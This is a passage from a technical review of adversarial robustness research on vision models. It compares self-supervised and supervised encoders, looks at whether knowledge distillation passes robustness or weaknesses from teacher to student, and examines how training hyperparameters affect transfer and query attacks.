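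MoCo v3 was more robust than a supervised model in one study and less robust in another. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a MoCo v3 ViT-B/16, which kept 11.9% accuracy under PGD at 1/255, compared with 8.8% for their supervised ViT-B/16. Gupta and colleagues tested MoCo v3 with the same architecture and a linear classifier, and it kept 2.4%, compared with 27.5% for their supervised model. Fine-tuning may explain why MoCo v3 did better in the first comparison, but the two supervised models differ by nearly 19 points, a larger gap than between the two MoCo v3 results. The supervised models have almost the same clean accuracy (81.8% and 81.1%), so the gap between them must come from the weights, the PGD settings or both.

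Self-supervised models mostly lose their advantage in tasks other than classification. Çağatan and colleagues tested segmentation, where the model labels every pixel, with frozen backbones. The supervised backbone suffered the largest relative loss on one dataset and the smallest on another. In object detection, the supervised model lost the most on a large set of everyday photographs, but four of the self-supervised models did as badly or worse on a set of images of people.

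### Attacks on the features

An attacker can also ignore the classifier and target the features directly. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, look for the perturbation that turns the image's features as far as possible from their original direction:

$$\min_{x'}\; \cos\big(f(x')-\mu,\; f(x)-\mu\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

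Here μ is the average feature vector over a sample of training images. Subtracting it matters because some encoders' features all lie far from zero, so even unrelated images have feature vectors that point in similar directions. The attack takes 50 PGD steps at 8/255 and needs no labels.

Many applications use the same public encoder, so one set of perturbed images can disrupt several of them. Pulfer and colleagues found that attacks on the encoder's features transferred across tasks, including classification, segmentation and image retrieval. Attacks aimed at a particular task damaged that task more but transferred less well to others.

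An encoder that resists feature attacks may still give wrong labels under a class attack. With a linear classifier, a change in the features matters only if it shrinks G, which depends on the single direction $w_y - w_k$. A small change in that direction can flip the label even when a large change in other directions does not. In *Backbone is All You Need* (2026), detectors of AI-generated images built on frozen encoders, including DINOv2, resisted attacks on the encoder's features much better than attacks on the linear layer that followed.

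DINOv2 is one of the most widely used self-supervised encoders, but its features are not secure against an attacker who has its weights. In *Robustness Tokens* (2025), a feature attack turned the features of the small and base versions almost at right angles to the originals, and both versions' classification accuracy fell to 0.0%. PGD also reduces the accuracy of ordinary supervised networks to about zero, so this result doesn't make DINOv2 worse than a supervised encoder. Pulfer and colleagues cite earlier work in which the original DINO was no more secure than supervised models. Both 2025 papers appeared before DINOv2's successor, DINOv3, so they don't show whether its larger-scale training changed anything.

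### What differs between public checkpoints

Most of these studies compare downloaded models, which differ in much more than whether their pretraining used labels.

| Model | Backbone | Pretraining data | Augmentation or target | Classifier in these tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch supervised | ResNet-50 | ImageNet with labels | crops and flips | trained with the backbone |
| BYOL | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | crops, colour distortion and others | linear or fine-tuned |
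| MoCo v3 | ResNet-50 or ViT | ImageNet | strong augmentation | linear or fine-tuned |
| MAE | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | masking, raw pixels as target | fine-tuned |
| BEiT | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, plus a tokenizer from the image generator DALL-E | masking, codebook entries as target | fine-tuned |
| DINOv2 | ViT with 14-pixel patches | LVD-142M, a larger curated set that includes ImageNet | self-distillation and masking | head on frozen features |

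The smaller DINOv2 models further complicate the comparison because they are distilled from the largest one. The supervised ResNet-50 in the study by Çağatan and colleagues has the same clean accuracy, 76.13%, as PyTorch's older weights, which were trained with the classic 90-epoch recipe. The self-supervised models were trained for much longer, up to 1,000 epochs for MoCo v3.

Training length doesn't seem to explain MoCo v3's advantage. A version trained for 100 epochs kept 5.4% accuracy under the L2 attack, compared with 4.8% for the 1,000-epoch version and 1.9% for the supervised model.

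Augmentation is a more serious confound. Çağatan and colleagues tested BYOL models with parts of the usual augmentation removed. Under the same L2 attack, the version without colour distortion kept 1.2% accuracy, and the version with only crops and colour changes kept 1.9%. Three models with the full augmentation kept 3.4% to 3.7%. With reduced augmentation, BYOL was no better than the supervised network, so its advantage may come largely from the augmentation. Training a supervised ResNet-50 with BYOL's augmentation would test this directly. Huang and colleagues suspect that MoCo v3's advantage also comes largely from augmentation, since masked methods do not use such strong augmentation.

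Çağatan and colleagues put more emphasis on the methods themselves. The average loss of accuracy across all attacks was 71% for the first version of MoCo, 52% for the second and 46% for the third. They credit this improvement mainly to extra layers used during pretraining. But they acknowledge that augmentation also differed between versions, and batch size changed too.

Because of these differences, the evidence does not support a general claim that self-supervised models are easier or harder to fool than supervised ones. The finding that MAE is easier to fool than other fine-tuned ViT-B/16s is better supported, because the models share a backbone and the result holds under several attacks, though the fine-tuning settings may be the cause. The CIFAR result from Gupta and colleagues is also fairly well supported, but it covers only one kind of contrastive training on small images.

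### Transfer from self-supervised features

Attackers can also use self-supervised models as surrogates to craft images that fool other models. In *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a network to generate perturbations that disrupt the internal features of DINO and MAE. The perturbed images often fooled CNNs, ViTs and a network with neither convolutions nor attention, though the attacker had used none of these to make them. Attacking DINO and MAE together worked better than attacking either alone, which fits the researchers' view that DINO captures overall shape while MAE captures local texture.

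This shows that self-supervised features are useful to an attacker, not that DINO and MAE are themselves easier to fool. Pretraining data could also affect transfer, so Wu and colleagues used the original DINO instead of DINOv2, whose much larger training set would have made the comparison with ImageNet-trained surrogates unfair.

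## Does a distilled model inherit its teacher's weaknesses?

Self-supervised pretraining influences a classifier through its starting weights. A distilled student imitates its teacher throughout training, so it may come to resemble the teacher under attack as well. Papers on the subject make three separate claims:

- Distillation makes a student robust, whatever the teacher.
- A student inherits the robustness of a robust teacher.
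- A student inherits its teacher's particular weaknesses, so perturbations that fool the teacher are more likely to fool the student.

Stronger attacks have refuted the claim that distillation alone protects a student. There is better evidence that a student inherits its teacher's weaknesses, but how much it inherits depends on the loss, the teacher and the two architectures.

### Defensive distillation

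In 2016, Papernot and colleagues proposed distillation as a defence. They trained a network at a high temperature, trained a second network of the same architecture on the first one's softened probabilities, and reset the temperature to 1 when using the second network. On one network, this reduced the success rate of their attack, which alters a small number of pixels, from about 95% to under 0.5%.

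*Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) attributes this gain to gradient masking. If training at temperature 100 leaves the true class 10 units above the others after the logits are divided by 100, its raw logit is 1,000 above theirs. At temperature 1, the loss gradient then rounds to zero, but the decision boundary stays where it was.

Carlini and Wagner's attacks search for the smallest perturbation that closes the gap between the true class's logit and another class's. The gradient of that gap does not vanish when the probabilities saturate, so the attacks can still use it. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner reported that the attacks succeeded 100% of the time on both distilled and ordinary networks.

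Ordinary distillation doesn't even appear to protect the student. Goldblum and colleagues distilled a ResNet-18 with standard training into another ResNet-18 and a MobileNetV2, at temperature 30. All three models had clean accuracy between 93.5% and 94.9% on CIFAR-10, and a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255 reduced all three to 0.0%. The gradients were informative here, probably because the teacher itself had trained at the usual temperature. A student that matches such a teacher ends up with logits of ordinary size.

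### Perturbations that fool the teacher

In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether students inherit a teacher's specific weaknesses. They perturbed 5,000 ImageNet test images with five steps of I-FGSM to fool a teacher, then tested the students on only the images that changed the teacher's prediction, about 85% of them.

The experiment compared an independent student, trained on labels alone, with students from three kinds of distillation. The first trained the student to match the teacher's soft labels. The hint method trained it to match the teacher's features at an intermediate layer. The contrastive method brought the two networks' final features together for the same image and pushed them apart for different images. The table gives the share of images that fooled each student, averaged over two training runs.

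| Teacher and student | Network used to make the images | Independent | Soft labels | Hint | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 | teacher | 44.2% | 52.0% | 48.3% | 50.5% |
| VGG-19 to VGG-11 | teacher | 62.3% | 69.7% | 79.8% | 70.5% |
| VGG-19 to ResNet-18 | teacher | 36.2% | 43.0% | 47.7% | 49.0% |
| ViT-B/32 to ResNet-18 | teacher | 21.9% | 21.6% | 23.3% | 23.5% |
| VGG-19 to VGG-11 | a separate ResNet-18 | 69.0% | 70.5% | 70.7% | 70.6% |

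With a CNN teacher, every distilled student was easier to fool than the independent student. The increase was 4 to 8 points for the ResNet pair, so an attacker who has the teacher gains some advantage, but the independent student already misclassified nearly half of these images.

The last row is a control for whether distillation simply weakens students, in which case images made on an unrelated network should also fool them more often. The distilled VGG-11s did only about 1.5 points worse than the independent one on such images, compared with 7 to 17 points worse on images made on their teacher. Subtracting the 1.5 points leaves a teacher-specific effect of roughly 6 points for soft labels and 16 for hints. Ojha and colleagues ran this control on only one pair of architectures.

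Higher accuracy doesn't explain the effect either. The ResNet-50's adversarial images still more often fooled distilled ResNet-18s selected to be no more accurate than the independent student. The pattern held for three pairs of CNNs on CIFAR-100, where the largest increase was from 31.2% to 62.6%.

A ViT teacher passed on almost nothing to a ResNet-18. Ojha and colleagues suspect this is because the two architectures process images too differently. In a related test with a Swin transformer as the teacher, the student's features became more like the teacher's only at the output.

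Their explanation for inheritance is geometric. A label shows only which side of the decision boundary an image is on, and many boundaries fit the same labels. The teacher's outputs also reflect how far away its boundary lies. Take a linear teacher with two classes that gives an image of m pixel values the score

$$z = w_t^\top x + b_t$$

A linear student with m weights and an offset has m + 1 unknowns, so if it matches a linear teacher's scores on m + 1 images in general position, it must have the same weights and offset as the teacher. The two models then have the same gradient, and every adversarial example for the teacher also fools the student. This argument doesn't cover deep networks, which have far more weights and match the teacher only partly. Attackers can also exploit the resemblance between student and teacher by training surrogate models on teacher labels, and *Teach Me to Trick*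 (2025) uses several teachers at once for this purpose.

### When robustness survives plain distillation

Goldblum and colleagues also asked whether a student becomes robust if it copies an adversarially trained teacher on clean images only. They used the soft distillation loss given earlier, which weights the teacher's outputs by β and the true labels by 1 − β, so the student doesn't use the labels when β = 1.

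An adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 44.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255. A ResNet-18 student kept 40.1% and a MobileNetV2 student 38.2%, although neither had met an adversarial example in training. Small changes in β removed most of this robustness from the MobileNetV2 student:

| Weight on the teacher (β) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 76.9% | 38.2% |
| 0.99 | 82.9% | 28.4% |
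| 0.95 | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| 0.90 | 92.3% | 8.0% |
| 0.70 | 92.3% | 7.5% |
| 0.50 | 92.1% | 2.7% |

The teacher's clean accuracy was 76.5%. To reach 92%, the student must correctly classify many images that the teacher gets wrong, and it presumably does so by relying on fragile patterns that adversarial training had stopped the teacher from using.

Temperature mattered much less. Robust accuracy was 35.4% at temperature 1 and about 38% to 39% at every setting from 10 to 100. Augmentation with flips and crops let the student copy the teacher at more points and raised robust accuracy moderately, from 32.1% to 38.2%. Adding adversarial examples made on the teacher raised it only to 38.3%.

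A more robust teacher could produce a less robust student. An adversarially trained WideResNet with 45.8% robust accuracy produced a MobileNetV2 with only 5.5%, even at β = 1. Another WideResNet had 56.6% robust accuracy, and its student had 21.7%. That teacher was trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs on clean and perturbed images. On CIFAR-100, the teacher had 28.4% robust accuracy and the student had 1.3%.

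To fix this, Goldblum and colleagues introduced adversarially robust distillation (ARD). At each step they perturb the image to fool the student, then train the student to match the teacher's output on the clean image. With the TRADES teacher, a MobileNetV2 reached 50.4% robust accuracy, compared with 46.9% for ordinary adversarial training of the same network. Much of that robustness comes from the perturbed images rather than the teacher, since ARD with a ResNet-18 teacher with no robustness still gave 44.6%.

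### Why another study found that robustness is lost

Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021) conclude in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* that standard distillation fails to preserve robustness. They too distilled a TRADES-trained WideResNet into a MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, and the student was only 6.0% accurate under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

Most of the disagreement comes from how much weight each paper gives the labels in "standard distillation." Shao and colleagues weighted the labels and the teacher equally, while Goldblum and colleagues used the teacher alone by default. At equal weights, Goldblum and colleagues found just 2.7% with their ResNet-18 teacher, so the two sets of measurements agree well when the settings match.

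The conclusion also depends on the perturbation budget. At 1/255, the student that Shao and colleagues trained with plain distillation kept 42.7% accuracy, compared with 7.4% for a MobileNetV2 with standard training. The student inherited some robustness, but too little to withstand a larger attack. They found no such benefit on ImageNet, where a ResNet-18 distilled from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 1.5% accuracy under PGD at 0.003 (about 0.8/255), slightly less than the 2.0% of an ordinary ResNet-18.

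### Aligning the input gradients

Two networks can give the same output on an image and still react differently to small changes in it. Plain distillation compares outputs only at the training images, so it doesn't directly constrain the slopes there. Shao and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the distance between the two loss gradients:

$$\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(f_s(x),y)-\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(f_t(x),y)\big\|_2$$

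where $f_s$ is the student and $f_t$ the teacher. The method needs no adversarial examples, which makes it cheaper than ARD.

To see why this should help, write $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ for the two losses and replace each with its tangent at the clean image. If γ is the largest error of that approximation within the budget, then

$$|\ell_s(x+\delta)-\ell_t(x+\delta)| \le \ell_s(x)+\ell_t(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x\ell_s-\nabla_x\ell_t\|+\gamma_s+\gamma_t$$

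The student's loss under attack stays close to the teacher's when both networks classify the clean image well, their gradients agree and both losses are nearly linear. Shao and colleagues also prove that a student is at least as robust as its teacher if its total training loss is zero. But that loss compares the student's outputs with both the labels and the teacher's outputs, so it can reach zero only if the teacher gives every correct label a probability of 1, which real robust teachers don't.

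The next table shows their CIFAR-10 results, all from training with equal weights on the labels and the teacher. The last column gives the average distance between the student's and teacher's gradients on 1,000 test images.

| Training of the MobileNetV2 | Clean | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 8/255 | Gradient distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no teacher | 91.8% | 7.4% | 0.0% | 4.10 |
| Plain distillation | 92.6% | 42.7% | 6.0% | 1.96 |
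| Distillation with gradient alignment | 93.0% | 60.7% | 17.8% | 0.59 |
| ARD | 91.7% | 80.4% | 20.7% | 0.57 |
| ARD with gradient alignment on perturbed images | 90.7% | 81.8% | 27.5% | 0.38 |

Plain distillation halves the gradient distance, and gradient alignment reduces it by a further 70%. ARD and gradient alignment have almost the same distance but very different accuracy at 1/255, so gradient distance isn't the whole explanation. The ARD student's loss was also closer to linear.

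On ImageNet, gradient alignment transferred some robustness from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to a pretrained ViT-S/16. Fine-tuning with alignment raised the ViT's accuracy under AutoAttack from 6.0% to 32.6% at a perturbation size of 0.003, with clean accuracy almost unchanged at 77.7%. At 0.01 (about 2.6/255), the ViT's accuracy was only 1.1%, compared with 30.0% for the teacher. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch with the same teacher also became more robust, but its clean accuracy was 54.2%, compared with 66.3% from plain distillation.

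Some of the benefit comes from something other than the teacher's robustness. When Shao and colleagues aligned a ResNet-18 student with an ordinary, non-robust ViT-S/16 teacher, the student kept 25.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation radius of 0.003, while the teacher kept only 6.0%. The alignment penalty may work partly by making the student's loss smoother, as penalties on the input gradient do.

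### Which teachers pass on robustness or errors

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the reason strong teachers sometimes fail to training images that a student cannot learn to classify robustly. For each student architecture, they trained 60 networks, using six methods and ten random seeds, and stopped each at its best robust accuracy. All 60 MobileNetV2s got the same 8,979 training images wrong, compared with 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for a large WideResNet. A large teacher can therefore be confident about images that a small student cannot learn.

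Lee and Chung analyse a two-class model in which the student lacks the feature that such images require. If $f_S$ and $f_T$ are the two networks' scores for the correct class and σ is the logistic function, the derivative of the distillation loss with respect to the student's score is

$$\sigma(f_S)-\sigma(f_T)$$

When a student finds no usable evidence in an image, it gives a score of 0. If the teacher's score is also 0, the derivative of the loss is zero and training doesn't change the student. If the teacher gives a confident score of 5, the derivative is about −0.49, so training keeps pushing the student's score up. The student can raise its score only by memorising noise in the image, which makes it less robust on other images.

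The student's limitation is an assumption of the theoretical model, so the proof shows only that confident supervision can cause the failure. In experiments on real images, a teacher's uncertainty on the unlearnable images was a strong indicator of the student's robustness. Lee and Chung suggest choosing teachers by this uncertainty instead of by robust accuracy.

*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) finds that distilled students were more robust when more of the adversarial examples made on them also fooled the teacher. Its method gives those examples more weight.

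Both papers concern students that train on adversarial examples, where gains can depend on the attack used to measure them. In CIFAR-10 tests in *DARD* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a ResNet-18 trained with ARD scored higher against PGD than one trained with ordinary adversarial training (50.7% versus 49.7%), but lower against AutoAttack (45.8% versus 46.6%).

For ordinary distillation, the teacher's training recipe affects how much the student copies. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) distilled ResNet-50s into students of the same architecture on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. As controls, they used independently trained networks and students whose "teacher" gave every class the same probability. Without strong augmentation, the teacher classified 99.98% of the training images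 correctly, and distillation raised agreement with its mistakes on test images by only about 0.2 points over the best control. When the teacher had trained with RandAugment, the increase was about 12 points, far more than the increase in agreement on images the teacher classified correctly.

A teacher that fits its training set almost perfectly gives outputs that barely differ from the labels, so the student can learn little from them beyond the labels. This may also be why Goldblum and colleagues' adversarially trained WideResNet passed on so little. Its student reached 92.5% clean accuracy, 8 points above the teacher, as if it had trained mainly on labels. On full ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 teacher and a ResNet-18 student, Mason-Williams and colleagues again found that the student copied the teacher's errors more than its correct answers, but the evidence of transfer was clear only when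 the teacher's outputs had 90% of the weight. These errors were on clean images, so they don't show directly that adversarial weaknesses follow the same pattern.

### Distilled DeiT models in a comparison

The DeiT family includes ViTs trained with and without distillation. The distilled versions learned from the class that a RegNetY CNN ranked highest for each image. The RegNetY had standard training, which gives no reason to expect the distilled models to be robust in white-box tests. The distilled models also have an extra input token and a second output layer, and they normally average the two layers' outputs, so a white-box attack should target that average.

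Inherited weaknesses are more of a problem in transfer tests. If a distilled DeiT inherits some of its teacher's weaknesses, adversarial examples from CNN surrogates may fool it more often than they fool an undistilled ViT. A comparison that uses the distilled version could then understate how well ViTs resist these examples, and readers could wrongly attribute the result to the architecture.

It is unknown whether DeiT's students inherit a CNN teacher's weaknesses. Ojha and colleagues did not test a CNN teacher with a transformer student, and their results for a transformer teacher with a CNN student suggest that little may carry over. DeiT's students also receive only the teacher's top choice, which contains less information about the teacher's decision boundary than soft labels do. The gradient-alignment results show that a ViT can take on properties of a CNN teacher, but only with a loss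 that DeiT does not use.

The control from Ojha and colleagues would settle the question. A researcher could make adversarial examples on the RegNetY teacher and on an unrelated CNN, then test both sets on distilled and undistilled DeiT models of the same size. If the distilled model is weaker than the undistilled one only against the teacher's examples, it has inherited the teacher's weaknesses. Until someone runs that test, the undistilled DeiT is the safer choice for comparing architectures, and any study that uses the distilled model should name its teacher and avoid using that teacher as a surrogate.

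## Do the learning rate, its schedule, weight decay and the optimiser matter?

The numerical settings of a training run can change how easily a network is fooled, but the direction depends on the attack. A very low learning rate protects a network against adversarial examples made on other models, but makes it easier to fool for an attacker who can query it. The learning-rate schedule affects how useful a network is as a surrogate for attacking other models. There is less evidence on the optimiser itself.

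### How the settings affect smoothness

In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2026) varied the learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size of SGD. They expected these settings to matter because of their effect on sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the weights.

A simple case shows how the learning rate limits sharpness. Suppose the loss is hw²/2 for a single weight w, where h is the curvature. One gradient step with learning rate η gives

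$$w \;\leftarrow\; w - \eta h w = (1-\eta h)\,w$$

The weight approaches the minimum at zero only if the curvature h is below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Above that limit, every step overshoots by more than the last. Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 therefore cannot settle in a minimum with curvature above 20, while a rate of 0.001 allows curvature up to 2,000. Earlier studies that Zimmer and Karame cite found roughly this inverse relationship between learning rate and curvature in neural networks, including those trained with SGD on small batches.

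A higher ratio of learning rate to batch size tends to produce flatter minima. Momentum of 0.9 can make steps in a steady direction ten times longer, so it acts partly like a higher learning rate. Researchers have linked the product of learning rate and weight decay to an implicit penalty on the network's gradients.

Attackers change pixels, not weights, but the two are connected. In a fully connected first layer with weights W, a change δ to the image x changes the layer's output by Wδ. The following change to the weights would have the same effect:

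$$\Delta W = \frac{W\delta\,x^\top}{\|x\|^2}, \qquad \text{since} \quad \Delta W\,x = W\delta$$

If small changes in the weights barely change the loss, the matching changes in the pixels can't change it much either. Zimmer and Karame checked this link on 100 CIFAR-10 images and found that the loss curved more strongly in input space for networks trained with lower learning rates.

### Opposite results for transfer and query attacks

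Most of the experiments used ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 for up to 200 epochs, with early stopping and a cosine schedule. Zimmer and Karame changed one setting at a time and averaged three runs. They attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test images with perturbations of up to 8/255, including any images that the target model already misclassified.

The transfer attack, Common Weakness, generated adversarial examples on ten surrogate models of various architectures, all trained with default settings. The query attack was Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, limited to 500 queries per image. The table shows how learning rate affected a single network on each dataset.

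| Learning rate | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, transfer | CIFAR-10, query | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, transfer | ImageNet, query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 93% | 0% | 26% | 67% | 11% | 31% |
| 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% | 69% | 11% | 34% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% | 65% | 14% | 30% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

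On CIFAR-10, cutting the learning rate to a tenth of the default made almost no difference to robustness against transfer attacks. Robustness improved only at much lower rates, which also reduced clean accuracy. Zimmer and Karame say their findings hold on ImageNet too. The direction is the same there, but the loss of clean accuracy is much larger relative to the gain in robustness. A learning rate of 0.001 raised accuracy under the transfer attack by 9 points and lowered clean accuracy by 22 points.

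According to the abstract, a lower learning rate improves robustness to transfer attacks "by up to 64%". This figure is a difference in percentage points for an ensemble of three ResNet-18s, each trained on a separate third of the data, with their logits averaged. The ensemble's accuracy under the transfer attack rose from 2% at a learning rate of 0.4 to 66% at 0.001, while its clean accuracy fell from 92% to 83%. Compared with the default rate of 0.1, where the ensemble scored 7%, the gain was 59 points. For a single network, the gain was at most 49 points.

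The figure for query attacks, "up to 28%", is also in percentage points and comes from ensembles. In a three-member ensemble, accuracy under the query attack rose from 20% at a learning rate of 0.0001 to 48% at 0.1. For a single network, it rose by at most 16 points.

### Weight decay, momentum and batch size

The next table gives the accuracy of a single CIFAR-10 network at both ends of each range, on clean images, under the transfer attack and under the query attack.

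| Setting | Default | Lowest value | Result | Highest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | 0.000001 | 88%, 16%, 27% | 0.01 | 79%, 11%, 16% |
| Momentum | 0.9 | 0.8 | 95%, 0%, 28% | 0.99 | 84%, 4%, 17% |
| Batch size | 128 | 32 | 94%, 0%, 36% | 2,048 | 91%, 27%, 28% |

Very low weight decay helped against transfer attacks, but the results were erratic. Accuracy was 27% at a coefficient of 0.000002, 41% at 0.000004 and 18% at 0.000008. The highest weight decay also helped a little, which does not fit the smoothness explanation and may reflect a network that had trained badly. Varying momentum between 0.8 and 0.95 made no difference to a single network.

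Large batches gave a clearer gain, though smoothness may not fully explain it. With a fixed learning rate, a batch of 2,048 reduces the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16. Lowering the learning rate to about 0.006 would reduce the ratio by the same amount, but networks trained at 0.004 and 0.008 kept only 5% and 1% accuracy under the transfer attack, compared with 27% for the large batch. The large batch also means one-sixteenth as many updates per epoch, so the network may have been less fully trained.

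Small differences in accuracy under the query attack mean little. All four sets of single-network results include the default settings, and accuracy with those settings under this attack was 26%, 28%, 29% and 34%. That spread is as large as many of the effects that Zimmer and Karame attribute to the settings.

### Why a low learning rate blocks transfer

Zimmer and Karame argue that less smooth targets resist transfer because their loss varies in ways that a typical surrogate's does not. They support this with an upper bound on the probability of transfer, in which the target G contributes the term

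$$\frac{\xi_G}{m_G - \varepsilon B_G\left(1+\sqrt{(1+\bar{\mathcal S})/2}\right) - \bar\sigma_G\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $\xi_G$ is the target's average loss on ordinary images, $m_G$ is the smallest loss any wrong label can have, and $B_G$ limits the length of the target's gradient. $\bar{\mathcal S}$ is the highest gradient similarity between the surrogate and the target, and $\bar\sigma_G$ is the target's largest curvature in input space.

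The formula alone does not support the argument about smoothness, because more curvature shrinks the denominator and raises the bound. A less smooth target would therefore seem more exposed. The bound can fall only if gradient similarity falls enough to compensate.

Zimmer and Karame compared a fixed surrogate, trained at a learning rate of 0.1, with targets trained at different rates, using all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The median cosine similarity between surrogate and target gradients fell from around 0.25 at high target learning rates towards zero at low ones. This drop is probably the better explanation of the result, and it fits the role of gradient similarity in Zhang and colleagues' work on surrogates.

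The protection may depend on the attacker's choice of surrogate. All ten surrogates used the default settings, and the study did not test whether an attacker who suspected a low learning rate would do better by training surrogates the same way. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, matching the target's recipe helped against some targets but not others.

For query attacks, Zimmer and Karame use an earlier result by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. If an attacker must raise the loss by c to change the label, and g is the gradient at the original image, the perturbation must have a length of at least

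$$\|\delta\| \;\ge\; \frac{c}{\|g\|} - 2\sigma\,\frac{c^2}{\|g\|^3}$$

Higher curvature σ reduces the lower bound on the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example, so a less smooth network may have adversarial examples closer to the image. The bound applies to any attack, which suggests that low learning rates should also make networks more vulnerable to white-box attacks, but Zimmer and Karame did not run any.

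The query results show that a low learning rate does not remove nearby adversarial examples. The single network trained at a rate of 0.0001 kept 48% accuracy under the transfer attack but only 13% under Square Attack with the same perturbation budget. Within 500 queries, Square Attack found adversarial examples that the transfer attack had missed.

### Tuning for both attacks

Zimmer and Karame searched 100 combinations of settings for ones that resist both transfer and query attacks. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters the best settings found so far. The best single network had 87% accuracy on clean images, 51% under transfer attacks and 30% under query attacks.

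Its learning rate was 0.129, slightly above the default, with a batch size of 1,024 and weight decay of about 0.00002. A low learning rate is therefore not the only way to obtain the gain against transfer attacks. Because the settings interact, it is also risky to draw conclusions from changing one at a time.

Adversarial training was still much better than tuning the ordinary settings. An adversarially trained network of the same architecture reached 69% accuracy under transfer attacks and 68% under query attacks, with clean accuracy one point lower. Tuning takes less compute, but it mainly blocked one type of attack.

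### An earlier study with a different question

*On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning Against Transfer Attacks* by Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2025) tested whether an ensemble is harder to fool when its members differ in schedule, optimiser and architecture. Zimmer and Karame later cite this study as showing that these choices have little effect on robustness, which is a different question from the one it tested.

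Researchers built ensembles of three, five or seven networks. In some ensembles, all members had the same optimiser, schedule and architecture, while in others, one or more of these was chosen at random for each member, from lists that included nine optimisers and five schedules. The researchers then tuned the learning rate, momentum and weight decay separately for every member. For a baseline, they trained standard ensembles with published training code instead.

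The attacks were Common Weakness and two related methods at 8/255, on every image in the test set. A success was any change in the predicted label. Andreina and colleagues fitted a linear regression to robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which gave these effects:

| Change to the ensemble | Effect on robust accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One more member | +2.9 points | 2.5 to 3.2 |
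| Independently tuned members | +34.5 points | 32.6 to 36.4 |
| Different optimisers | −0.1 points | −1.3 to 1.0 |
| Different architectures | +0.8 points | −0.4 to 1.9 |
| Different schedules | −0.9 points | −2.0 to 0.3 |

These results provide little evidence about whether one optimiser produces more robust networks than another. Even if SGD networks were much harder to fool than Adam networks, an ensemble mixing the two could still score about the same as the average of the unmixed ensembles. The result for architecture has the same limitation.

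The large effect of tuning is confounded with a change in how the data were divided. Members of the tuned ensembles each trained on a separate part of the data, while members of the standard ensembles saw all of it. The later study helps to separate the two effects because it includes ensembles trained each way with identical settings. At the default learning rate, ensembles whose members saw all the data scored 0% under transfer, whatever their size. With separate data, the scores were 7% for three members, 45% for five and 63% for seven. Splitting the data can therefore produce a large gain without any tuning.

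On FashionMNIST, a dataset of small images of clothing, tuning had no significant effect. But standard ensembles already had an estimated robust accuracy of about 94% or more in the regression, which left little room for improvement.

The two studies are compatible. The learning rate, weight decay and batch size can change how well a target model resists transferred adversarial examples. Mixing optimisers or schedules within an ensemble adds little once each member has its own tuned settings and training data. Neither study compares SGD with Adam, or a step schedule with a cosine one, on otherwise identical single networks.

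### Transfer peaks when the learning rate falls

The schedule has a clearer effect on surrogates. In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) trained a ResNet-50 surrogate on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs with SGD and measured how well its adversarial examples transferred at every epoch. They started with a learning rate of 0.1 and divided it by 10 at epochs 50 and 100.

At each epoch, they ran 50 steps of I-FGSM at 4/255 on the surrogate, then tested the resulting adversarial images on ten fully trained targets. They used only images that all ten targets classified correctly when clean, and counted every misclassification by a target as a success.

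The success rate levelled off during the first 50 epochs, then jumped as soon as the learning rate dropped. It was highest between epochs 51 and 55 for every target. It then declined, jumped again after the second learning rate drop at epoch 100, and declined once more. Clean accuracy rose towards the end of training, so choosing the most accurate checkpoint would have given a worse surrogate.

To check that the learning rate was responsible for the peak, Gubri and colleagues trained five more surrogates, each with a single drop at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125. The peak followed the drop each time, although it was smaller after the drop at epoch 25, when the network was still learning quickly. With a constant learning rate there was no peak.

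On ImageNet, transfer also peaked shortly after a drop for eight of the ten targets. For the other two targets, both transformers, it levelled off at a low success rate.

Sharpness changed at the same moments. Gubri and colleagues measured the largest curvature of the loss and the total curvature over all weight directions. Both fell abruptly when the learning rate dropped, then rose slowly as training continued.

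This is consistent with the rule that lower learning rates allow sharper minima, because the two effects occur at different times. At a high learning rate, the weights bounce between the sides of a valley in the loss. When the rate falls, they first settle towards the bottom, where the loss is flatter. The lower rate then allows them to move gradually into narrower, sharper regions.

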